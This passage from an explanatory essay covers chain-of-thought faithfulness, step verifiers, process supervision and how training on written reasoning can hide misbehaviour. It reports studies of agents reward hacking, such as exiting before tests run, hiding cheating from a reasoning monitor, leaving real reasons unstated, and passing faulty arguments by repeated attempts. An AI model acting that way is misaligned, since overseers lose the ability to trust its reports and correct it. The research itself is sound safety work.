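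This reply is convincing for elaborate schemes. An agent that meant to prevent complaints by finding the mailbox that receives them, working out who reads it and deleting it at a quiet hour would probably have to write some of that down. The reply is less convincing for ordinary reasoning errors, which can be a single short inference such as "it has a backup, so I may delete it" or "they asked me to get rid of it, so I will". A model can make either inference without writing anything, then produce a longer and better argument for the reader.

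Chen and colleagues also found that models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. This need not count against the reply, because a model can copy an easy hint to a hard question instead of reasoning out the answer.

The argument shows that long reasoning must pass through the text, but not that a person can understand it there. A model could in principle use words with meanings other than their usual ones. The rewording test checks for this, since paraphrasing should remove such a private code, and Lanham and colleagues found no sign of one in 2023.

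### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research tries to observe the computation itself. One of its main tools is circuit tracing, which *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) explains. Much of a transformer's computation happens in blocks that turn one long list of numbers into another, and a single number seldom means anything by itself. Researchers therefore train a substitute for each block, called a transcoder, which gives nearly the same output but uses a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Because so few are active, people can often tell what a feature responds to, such as multiplication or the name of a city.

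The researchers then give the altered model a prompt and draw a diagram called an attribution graph. Its points are the words of the prompt, the active features and the candidates for the next word. Each arrow has a weight showing how much one point contributed to another. By following the arrows with large weights back from the answer, the researchers can see roughly where it came from.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel routes. One estimated that the sum was in the low nineties. The other worked out only the last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones to get 15, carrying the 1,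 and adding the tens.

The explanation describes a correct way to add, and every step in it is valid, but the model did not add that way. It probably learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and separately learned to add by whatever means gave the right digits. A checker would approve the explanation but learn nothing about how reliable the model's two actual routes are on other numbers.

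The model in this example gave its explanation after the answer, in reply to a question. If it had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" first, it could have used those figures to reach the total, and the text might have been faithful. The finding therefore applies only to a model's reports about its own reasoning, which are less trustworthy than written steps it needs to reach an answer.

The same paper also describes a case in which the model wrote its working before the answer. The researchers asked for 5 times the cosine of a large number, rounded down, and said they had got 4 by hand. The model can't calculate such a cosine internally. It wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, multiplied by 5 and got 4. The attribution graph showed that the model had worked backwards from the suggested 4 to find an intermediate figure that would lead to it. A step checker that accepted the 0.8 as a premise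 would find no error in the remaining steps.

Two 2026 studies try to detect such mismatches automatically. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought* builds a compact graph for selected sentences of the reasoning and looks for discrepancies between the graph and the text. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translate each layer's computation into words as the model writes, then train a classifier to recognise where the reasoning becomes unfaithful. They report that the method also works on other question sets and model designs. But such a classifier learns from examples labelled faithful or unfaithful, so it can hardly be more reliable than those labels.

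### Checking a step by its computation

If attribution graphs show how a model reached a step, they might also show whether the step is wrong. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues at Meta tested this in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025). Their method, circuit-based reasoning verification, judges a step from its attribution graph rather than by reading the text as a person would.

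The researchers first replace the relevant blocks of the model with transcoders. For each step the model writes, they build an attribution graph and prune it to the parts that account for most of the influence on the output, for example 80%. They then reduce the graph to a fixed list of measurements. These include how many features are active, how strongly they fire, which layers they are in, how densely they connect and the probability the model assigns to its next word. Finally, they train a classifier on the measurements from steps already labelled correct or incorrect, and use it to predict whether new steps are correct.

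The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from 2024, on three kinds of problem: evaluating expressions made of "true" and "false", arithmetic with single-digit numbers, and school word problems from GSM8K. For the first two kinds, a program and a larger language model each labelled the steps as right or wrong, and the researchers kept only the steps on which they agreed. For the word problems, the larger model labelled the steps and people reviewed a substantial part of the labels. As in ProcessBench, the researchers ignored all steps after the first wrong one.

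The main measure is the AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen wrong step as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 50%. The table gives the AUROC, in per cent, for each combination of training and test problems. The last row gives the best of ten simpler methods, which use the model's confidence or its raw activations.

| Classifier trained on | True/false expressions | Arithmetic | Word problems |
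|---|---|---|---|
| True/false expressions | 75.9 | 69.6 | 44.4 |
| Arithmetic | 61.6 | 92.5 | 57.0 |
| Word problems | 45.8 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| All three | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |
| Best simpler method | 58.8 | 76.5 | 62.6 |

When the training and test problems are the same kind, the method beats every alternative. The 92.5% for arithmetic is good evidence that wrong steps leave a trace in the computation. But a classifier trained on arithmetic does worse on word problems than the best simple method, and two of the combinations of training and test problems score below 50%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that different kinds of reasoning fail in different ways inside the network. Training on all three kinds at once recovers most of the loss, so a company could use the classifier to detect the kinds of error it had already collected, but it would have little reason to trust it on a new kind.

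Even the best of these figures is far from what a company would need. To catch 95% of the wrong arithmetic steps, the classifier also flags 37% of the correct ones. If those false alarms were independent, only about 1% of correct ten-step calculations would pass without a flag. On word problems, catching 95% of the wrong steps means flagging 80% of the correct ones. In the true/false expressions, only about 0.2% of steps are wrong, so almost all of the classifier's flags would be false alarms. Out of 10,000 steps, some 20 would be wrong, and to catch 19 of them the classifier would raise about 7,900 false alarms.

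Wrong steps are hard to detect partly because they look much like correct ones. When the researchers plotted the measurements, the wrong steps formed a cluster inside the larger cloud of correct steps. They call many of the failures near misses. Another part of the cloud contained only correct steps, so the method may be better at confirming that some steps are correct than at identifying wrong ones.

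The method's main advantage is that it can help researchers find what caused an error. In one example, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly found 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 and got 98, when it should have added 7 first. The classifier flagged the step, and the researchers traced the error to a feature in the last layer that was associated with multiplication and had fired too early. When they ran the model again with that feature held at zero, it wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and then 7 × 21 = 147, which is correct. In another case, they corrected an error by strengthening a feature that was too weak.

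Anyone who knows the order of operations could have found that mistake by reading, but not its cause, which a developer needs to know to prevent similar mistakes. Zhao and colleagues present the method as a scientific instrument for developers with full access to their model, and say it takes too much computation for everyday checking. They deliberately avoided reasoning models, whose searching and backtracking would have made the graphs harder to interpret. The graphs also describe a version of the model with transcoders in it, which only approximates the original.

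The classifier also predicts whether a step is correct, not whether it faithfully reports the reasoning that produced the answer. The agent that decided on deletion because of the words "Please get rid of S7", and then wrote a flawless argument, might well pass.

### How much can models do without writing?

The reply to the hint experiments depends on how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum expected models to keep needing the written chain for long sequences of reasoning in the near future. That may still be true, but what counts as long has changed since then.

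The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published new measurements on 2 December. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing any working, whereas the limit for the models tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

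The minutes measure how hard the problems are for people, not how long the model takes. They are also difficult to estimate. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used 37 sets of tasks, most of which allowed the model only a very short answer. It fitted a curve of the model's success against the time a person needs, to estimate the point where the model succeeds half the time. For the earlier GPT-5.5, that point was about 3 minutes.

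Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the sets, so the method could barely estimate its limit. The fitted curve put the limit at two and a half hours, with a very large margin of error. The researchers then added ten imaginary sets of longer tasks and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, which lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes. Dropping the sets that were too easy gave about 9 minutes. They settled on a range of 8 minutes to an hour, and thought the limit was probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

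One reader objected that there is no reason to score Astra zero on tasks nobody has given it, and that the data support only "somewhere north of 8 minutes". That seems right, but even 8 minutes is well above the figure for GPT-5.5. It also exceeds the authors' median forecast from a few months earlier, which was that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

The average hides large differences between tasks. Astra could follow a chain of ten look-ups, each pointing to the next, without making a mistake or writing anything. It solved 77% of a set of competition mathematics problems, up from 39% for GPT-5.5, but only 31% of sudokus and 15% of a similar kind of number puzzle. Its limit also falls to about a minute and a half if we require it to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%, so writing is still useful when a model needs to be reliable.

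Another result complicates the truncation and corruption tests. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the end of each question, Astra's score on the competition problems rose by about 12 percentage points. The numbers contain no reasoning, but they presumably help because the network computes something at every position in the text, so more positions allow more work in parallel, though not more steps in sequence. Lanham and colleagues saw no such benefit in 2023. If meaningless text can now improve an answer, a model's worse performance without its chain of thought no longer shows that it was using the chain's content.

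Much of the change seems to come from models getting better in general. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how far models can reason without writing and how well they can control what they write. Models could reason further without writing when their base model had lower perplexity, meaning it was better at predicting ordinary text. Lowering perplexity is the main aim of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Some changes to a network's design also improved this ability. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect chains of thought to become less informative as models improve.

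Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models are built, discusses reports that Astra passes information through some of its layers repeatedly. He explains that the extra passes add computation before the next word appears, so the model may need to write fewer intermediate steps. A larger model has the same advantage. If that is right, developers could not keep reasoning steps from going unwritten just by rejecting one unusual design.

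The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's documentation, which reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models".

Models are also getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning, and recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only with explicit instructions, so the results don't show how often models do it unprompted. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when they knew a monitor was reading it. Rewarding or penalising the written reasoning during training can also affect it.

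For the company, the important comparison is with the size of its own decisions. An engineer might need ten minutes to decide whether the agent may delete S7 under a handful of rules. A model like Astra can probably settle a decision of that size before it writes any reasoning. Migrating the whole payment system would take an engineer weeks, which is too long a task for the model to work out before it starts writing.

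### What a check of the text can certify

Checking the steps and the premises can show that an argument is sound, but not that the agent would decide differently if the facts were different or that it has written down everything it knew.

Omissions are harder for a solver to catch. Suppose the agent has read an email from a lawyer who expects a court order covering S7. It writes that S7 has a backup, that finance has released it, and that the rules therefore allow deletion. Every line is true, and the conclusion follows from the company's rules as written, but the agent never mentions the email, which was a reason to wait. If it ignored the email because it had already decided to delete S7, checking those lines will not uncover what was left out.

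The company can avoid part of this problem by making the decision depend on the text. Only a separate program may delete servers, and it looks up the facts and checks the agent's argument before issuing the command. The agent's hidden reasons can still affect which servers it proposes, but they can't get a server deleted without a sound argument. *Lie to Me* mentions a similar approach, in which a model translates a problem into symbols. The paper notes that this avoids the question of faithfulness for structured tasks but doesn't extend to open-ended ones.

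For open-ended work, the company has to test the agent's behaviour as well as read its reasoning. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability in terms of a system's actions, outputs and other available evidence, of which the chain of thought is only one kind. Before the agent handles real servers, engineers could give it hundreds of invented cases in pairs. In some pairs only the backup would differ, and in others only the wording of the request. If the agent's decision changes with the backup but not with the wording, it is deciding on the right grounds in those cases, regardless of the reasoning it writes.

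## Should models be trained on the quality of their written steps?

If those paired cases show that the agent decides on the wrong grounds, its developer can try to train it to reason better by rewarding good steps and penalising bad ones. Ought recommended this approach, which is called process supervision. Many people who work on monitoring think developers should instead leave the chain of thought out of the reward altogether, because a model rewarded for its written reasoning may learn to write reasoning that looks good, regardless of what it then does.

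The effect of rewarding a model for good written steps depends partly on whether those steps produced its answer, which a reviewer can't establish by reading them. Suppose the agent has decided to delete server S7 because somebody wrote "Please get rid of S7". It could write "They want it gone, so I'll delete it", or it could write a tidy argument from the company's rules. A reviewer who scores the steps will give the first a low mark and the second a high one, so training makes the tidy argument more likely. But the agent still deletes servers because of how people phrase their requests, and the engineers can no longer see this in its steps. If the agent instead uses its written argument to decide, better steps should lead to better decisions.

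### How step scores work

A process reward model is a language model that scores each step of a solution. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems. The labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and stopped at the first negative one. Most of the solutions they saw had a wrong answer but a high score from the current version of the reward model, because labels on those solutions were the most useful for training it. The researchers then trained a model based on GPT-4 to predict each step's label.

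To compare whole solutions, the researchers multiplied the step scores:

solution score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here pₖ is the estimated probability that step k is correct. A solution whose three steps score 0.99, 0.97 and 0.30 gets 0.29, so one doubtful step is enough to give the whole solution a low score. Adding steps also lowers the score. Lightman and colleagues also tried the lowest step score instead of the product, but the product worked better.

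A developer can use these scores to pick the best of several finished solutions, which leaves the model that wrote them unchanged. The developer can also train that model to write solutions that score well. The product of the step scores is riskier as a training reward, because a model could raise it by writing fewer, larger steps, which are the hardest for a reader to check.

### Right answers with better reasoning

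*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared process and outcome supervision on school word problems, using a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model. Some versions learned only from whether their final answers were right. The researchers had the model generate many solutions, trained it on those with the right answer, and repeated the cycle. Other versions began by imitating complete solutions written by people, which counts as process supervision because the model learns every step.

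The researchers also trained two kinds of reward model. The outcome reward model learned to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer. The process reward model learned from 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first major mistake. In some versions, the researchers then used the reward model's scores to train the system. With the process reward model, the system wrote 96 candidates for each step, kept the highest-scoring one, and continued from there. It then learned to imitate the solutions it had built.

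At test time, every system wrote 96 solutions to each problem and chose one, either by a majority vote on the answer or with a reward model. For each system, people then checked the reasoning in 200 solutions with right answers. The figures below are percentages.

| Training | Choice of solution | Wrong answers | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
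| Imitating people | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Right answers only | Outcome model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Imitating people | Outcome model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Imitating people | Process model | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Imitating people, then outcome model's scores | Outcome model | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Imitating people, then process model's scores | Process model | 12.9 | 3.8 |

The systems in the first two rows gave nearly the same share of wrong answers, so a developer who looked only at the answers would see hardly any difference between them. But the system that learned only from answers used faulty reasoning far more often when its answers were right.

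Uesato and colleagues describe their overall result as a fall in faulty reasoning from 14.0% to 3.4%. The 14.0% comes from earlier work with another company's model, so comparisons within the table are fairer. The small differences near the bottom mean little because raters often disagreed. The 3.4% could be as low as 0 if both raters had to find a mistake, or as high as 6.8% if one was enough.

Two results in the table weaken the simple case for training on step scores. First, the outcome model did about as well as the process model, although it was trained without step labels. Its predictions agreed more closely with people's judgements of the steps than with the outcomes it was trained on, presumably because recognising sound working is the easiest way to predict a right answer in school mathematics. The researchers warn that this may not hold elsewhere. Second, most of the improvement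 in reasoning came from choosing among finished solutions. With the process model, that alone reduced faulty reasoning from 11.4% to 3.5%. Further training on the process model's scores slightly lowered the share of wrong answers but did not measurably improve the reasoning.

### A "negative alignment tax"

Safer methods often make an AI system perform worse, a loss researchers call an alignment tax. Lightman and colleagues claim that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, meaning that it is safer and performs better. Choosing among up to 1,860 solutions per problem, their process reward model picked a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 problems, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model and 69.6% for a majority vote. On 234 questions from recent examinations in calculus, physics, chemistry and competition mathematics, the process model scored 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8%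 and the majority vote 61.3%.

The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers ran a smaller experiment in which only the kind of feedback differed. The large process model supplied the labels in place of people, and process supervision again gave better results. The researchers think Uesato and colleagues found similar rates of wrong answers with both kinds of feedback because that study had far fewer step labels.

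This is good evidence that step labels make a better judge of solutions, but much weaker evidence about training the model that writes them. Lightman and colleagues chose not to train that model on the scores, so their result cannot show how rewarding each step affects a model's reasoning. They also counted right answers rather than sound arguments. The better performance required people to label hundreds of thousands of steps in a subject where they could look up the final answer. A company that wanted a similar judge for server deletions would have to pay engineers to label steps without an answer key.

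### Why DeepSeek set step rewards aside

In January 2025 DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, which describes a reasoning model trained with very little supervision of its steps. An early version, R1-Zero, earned rewards only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the required place. During training, its score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

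The paper lists process reward models among the team's unsuccessful attempts, for mostly practical reasons. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. It is also hard to decide whether a step is correct, since models label steps unreliably and people cannot label enough of them. And once the reward comes from a model, the model being trained finds ways to exploit it, so the developer has to keep retraining the reward model. The team still thought process reward models were useful for ranking finished answers, but judged the benefit too small to justify the extra computation in large-scale training.

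That finding reflects the resources step checkers needed and how reliable they were in 2025. It leaves open whether a better one would be worth having. DeepSeek did train the chain of thought directly to some extent. R1-Zero's reasoning mixed languages, so for the final R1 the team added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This made the text easier to read but slightly reduced performance.

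### Rewarding proofs that a checker accepts

Rewarding right answers does not work for a proof, where the conclusion is known in advance. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), DeepSeek trained a model to grade proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for minor faults and 0 for a fatal error, and to explain what was wrong. At first this verifier could earn its reward by guessing the grade correctly and inventing faults to match, so the team trained a second model to check whether the faults existed.

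The model that writes proofs also has to grade its own work. Roughly, its reward is

0.76 × grade of the proof + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-assessment

If a proof has a fatal error, the first part of the score is zero. The model can still earn up to 0.24 if it reports the error, but earns nothing if it claims the proof is perfect. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, using a great deal of computation to write and check many attempts. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a very hard exam for undergraduates.

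DeepSeek's result shows that rewarding the quality of written arguments can work at a high level. However, the reward applied to the finished proof and self-assessment, which were meant for a reader, and not to what the model wrote while looking for the proof. The result is therefore weaker evidence against the monitoring camp's position than it first appears.

Others have used solvers to provide the reward. *LogicReward*, by Xu and colleagues, uses Isabelle to check each inference. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the best-scoring examples beat GPT-4o by 11.6% and o4-mini by 2% on tests of logic and language inference. A solver is less easily misled by persuasive wording than a language model, but its result still depends on the translation into formal logic and on any assumptions that a model added.

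Training makes those weaknesses matter more. The translator in the study of students' proofs repaired faulty steps even though no student was trying to exploit it. A model rewarded whenever a step passes will produce more steps that pass, including the kinds of faulty steps that the translator tends to repair. When rewards depend on a solver, people therefore need to occasionally check steps the solver has approved.

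### Prover-verifier games

A proof can also be correct but too hard for its reader to follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI studied this problem in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), again with school mathematics. A strong model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much weaker one, the verifier, judges them. The prover earns its reward by convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when its role is "helpful" and with wrong ones when its role is "sneaky". After each round the verifier trains on solutions of both kinds, which makes it harder to fool.

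People with limited time then checked the solutions. After training that rewarded only right answers, they made nearly twice as many mistakes in checking as they had before it. As the game went on, people got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's. Text that a weak model can check is apparently also easier for a person to check, at least in school mathematics.

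The helpful prover, trained to write legible solutions, gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained purely for right answers. This difference is an ordinary, positive alignment tax, measured in an experiment that trained the model writing the solutions. The game also requires problems with known answers, so that the verifier can learn which solutions were wrong, and it produces a model that is good at writing convincing errors.

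For S7, an engineer wants to see the helpful prover's habits in an argument submitted for approval. That doesn't settle whether the developer should train those habits into the agent's private reasoning.

### The case for leaving the reasoning alone

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* compares a chain of thought that isn't directly rewarded to a model's activations. Training changes both only through their contribution to the final result, so it doesn't directly push either to look harmless. A model may therefore write things in its reasoning that it has learned to leave out of its answers. The paper lists rewards for shorter reasoning, for a particular style and for valid steps among the pressures that could make the reasoning less revealing.

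*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) tested the argument at OpenAI with agents that write software. The agents earned rewards when a program passed its tests, and some learned to cheat, for instance by making the program exit before the tests had run, which developers call reward hacking. The monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model than the agent. It caught 95% of instances of two widespread cheats when it read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions, and 60% when it saw only the actions.

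The researchers then penalised another agent during training whenever the monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning. Under a little of this pressure, the agent became more capable and cheated no more than an agent trained without the penalty. Under more pressure, it kept cheating but stopped writing about it, and the monitor no longer noticed. Baker and colleagues doubt that a developer could tell when the penalty starts to produce hidden cheating. They suggest accepting somewhat worse or more expensive models to keep the reasoning readable, and call this sacrifice a monitorability tax.

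The blog post *The Most Forbidden Technique* turns this into an absolute ban on training against whatever you use to detect misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* is more flexible, accepting that some process supervision might improve a model's behaviour enough to justify a small loss of monitorability. It also warns against preserving the present arrangement unconditionally.

OpenAI has tried to follow the stricter rule since its first reasoning model. In the essay *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) explains that the company hid o1-preview's chain of thought from users partly so that nobody would feel pressure to make it presentable. A secondary reason was to stop competitors from training on it.

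Pachocki also reports that OpenAI can rely on this kind of monitoring less and less, and his essay gives three causes. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at controlling their written reasoning and are doing more reasoning without writing, two trends that AISI also found. Leaving the chain of thought unrewarded doesn't directly address any of these causes. As monitoring becomes less useful, developers give up less by training on the written steps, but that training is also less worthwhile if the model hardly needs the steps.

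### Google's accidental penalty

Google has since found a similar effect in a training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached a model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes this as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of cheating in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. Cheng (2026) quotes these figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

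If the 26% reflects a real rise in cheating, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were about 126 at the end. The number the model did not mention would have risen from 11 to 46, and the number it mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80. So the fall in suspicious words greatly overstates the fall in the number of shortcuts mentioned, and nearly all the change is extra cheating that a reader of the text would miss.

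This was one small run that did not contribute to any released model. But when Google hid the reasoning from the grader in a similar run, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change in the first run.

Developers also find it hard to keep the rule. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT means chain of thought) reports that a technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and a separate, much smaller one had already affected Opus 4.6. Redwood Research proposes a simple test for such leaks, which is to change only the reasoning in a sample of training episodes and see whether the reward changes.

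How much harm the errors did is unclear. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, but that these errors are not the main reason. He suspects that the models don't distinguish strongly between their reasoning and their answers, so training on the answers affects both.

Baker and colleagues, like Google, penalised signs of cheating and did not reward logical validity. A model can escape such a penalty by leaving a sentence out. A reward for valid steps also encourages the model to write a good argument, which may improve its answers on hard problems. Uesato and colleagues did reward good steps, but they did not test whether the model still mentioned its real reasons. A direct test would train one copy of the server agent on step scores and another only on outcomes, then give both copies the paired requests about S7. If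 the wording of the request affected the first copy's decisions as much as the second's, but the first copy mentioned the wording less often, that would justify the worry that rewarding validity also leads models to leave out their real reasons.

### Rewarding a separate justification

One possible compromise is to let the agent reason freely, then have it write a separate argument for the engineer, and reward only the argument. DeepSeekMath-V2 shows that a model can learn to write excellent arguments this way.

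Training a model on its final output can also change its private reasoning. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes experiments with Qwen3-4B, a small model. In one, the model had to work out whether an object would set off a detector, and lost reward for using the word "detector" in its answer. The word often disappeared from its private reasoning too, although the penalty did not apply there. In another, the model could pass a puzzle only by cheating, either by reading the answer from a file or by changing the program that checked it. After training penalized the phrase "ground truth" in its output, the phrase almost vanished from its reasoning too, but the model kept reading the file.

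The note suggests two causes. The same network writes both texts, so a habit learned in one carries over to the other. Also, the answer follows from the reasoning, so reasoning that looks innocent makes an innocent-looking answer more likely, and training reinforces both. In the discussion below the note, one of the researchers proposes a remedy for the second cause. Let r₁ be the reward for doing the task and r₂ the reward for the text of the justification. Let g₁ be the adjustment to the network that makes the reasoning more likely next time, and g₂ the same for the justification. Ordinary training applies

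(r₁ + r₂) × (g₁ + g₂)

and the modified version applies

r₁ × g₁ + (r₁ + r₂) × g₂

so the reward for a good-looking justification no longer reinforces the reasoning that led to it. For the first cause, the developer can use two separate networks, one to reason and one to write for the reader. In the note's experiments, a simple version of this sometimes preserved the forbidden word in the reasoning, but the results varied a lot. It would at most double the computation. A follow-up paper, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT* (2025), reports that remedies for the two causes improved the balance between monitorability and performance.

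These are toy experiments. The model was small, its cheat took almost no reasoning, and the researchers had designed the penalty to encourage concealment. Several readers expected larger models to be better at keeping the two texts separate, while Greenblatt's guess about Anthropic's models suggests the opposite. A reward for valid justifications might also have a milder effect than a ban on certain words, and it would not be a problem if the reward made the private reasoning more careful.

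Even with perfect separation, the justification the engineer receives may have little to do with the decision. The company would still have to check the premises and let a separate program carry out the deletion.

### Checking only at the time of use

The other compromise is to run the checker when the agent wants to act and reject bad arguments, but never train the agent on the checker's verdicts. Because the verdicts don't change the agent, it can't learn over many episodes what the checker misses.

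The older experiments support using the scores to choose among finished solutions better than they support using them in training. Nearly all the improvement in reasoning that Uesato and colleagues found came from choosing among finished solutions, and Lightman and colleagues tested only this use. DeepSeek found process reward models useful for ranking answers. But Uesato and colleagues' model had first learned to imitate human solutions, and it made 96 attempts at each problem. Baker and colleagues compared using their monitor during training with using it at deployment, and describe the results as mixed.

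Even without any training, an agent can get a faulty argument past a checker by trying repeatedly. Suppose finance has not released S7, so no sound argument for deleting it exists, and the checker wrongly approves 1% of faulty arguments. If the results are independent, an agent allowed 96 attempts has a 62% chance of getting at least one approved. When a checker chooses the best of many attempts at a mathematics problem, at least one is usually correct, but there may be no sound argument for deleting a server. The company should therefore allow only a few attempts before sending the case to an engineer.

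The developer also has to keep the checker's verdicts out of later training. If it trains the next model on the approved arguments, it still rewards the agent for passing the checker, only more slowly.

### Training the reasoning to be informative

A recent proposal would train the chain of thought after all, but without judging what it contains. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward reasoning for how much it reveals about the output that follows. For each request, the model writes several chains of thought z₁ to zₙ, each followed by an output. The reward for chain i is

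rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) × [log P(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log (average over k of P(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

Here x is the request, oᵢ is the output that followed chain i, and |oᵢ| is its length. The formula compares the output's probability after its own chain with its average probability across all the chains. Suppose the server agent writes four chains, and the one-word output "delete" has a probability of 0.8 after the first and 0.2 after each of the others. The average is 0.35, so the first chain's reward is log(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If the agent is equally likely to delete S7 after every chain, the reward is zero.

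A model could also earn this reward by inventing a private code, in which some harmless phrase always precedes a deletion. To discourage that, the method penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given chain. It also focuses on the least informative chains, so the model can't do well by making its clearest reasoning even clearer.

The researchers tested the method on a small coding model that they had trained to cheat and conceal it. A monitor reading the model's reasoning caught 1.4% of the cheating before they applied the method and 37.4% after, while false alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. When they rewarded longer reasoning instead, the monitor caught only 3.9%, so length explains little of the gain. They also tested the method on GPT-OSS-120B after training for brevity had made its reasoning less complete. The method recovered about 56% of the lost monitorability on a set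 of science questions and kept about 80% of the saving in length.

The monitor still missed more than 60% of the cheating, and Anwar and colleagues say that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to manipulate its reasoning. But the reward doesn't give the model any particular monitor's verdict, which removes one incentive to deceive that monitor.

This reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is valid. "S7 has a backup, therefore I may delete it" earns as much as a valid argument if it predicts the deletion equally well. This helps with checking, because the bad inference stays in the written reasoning, where a step checker can reject it. A developer could train the private reasoning to be informative, reward validity only in the separate justification, and let the company check both before the agent acts. There is some evidence for the parts, but these experiments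 did not test the combination, and training the justification could also change the private reasoning and undo some of the first reward's effect.
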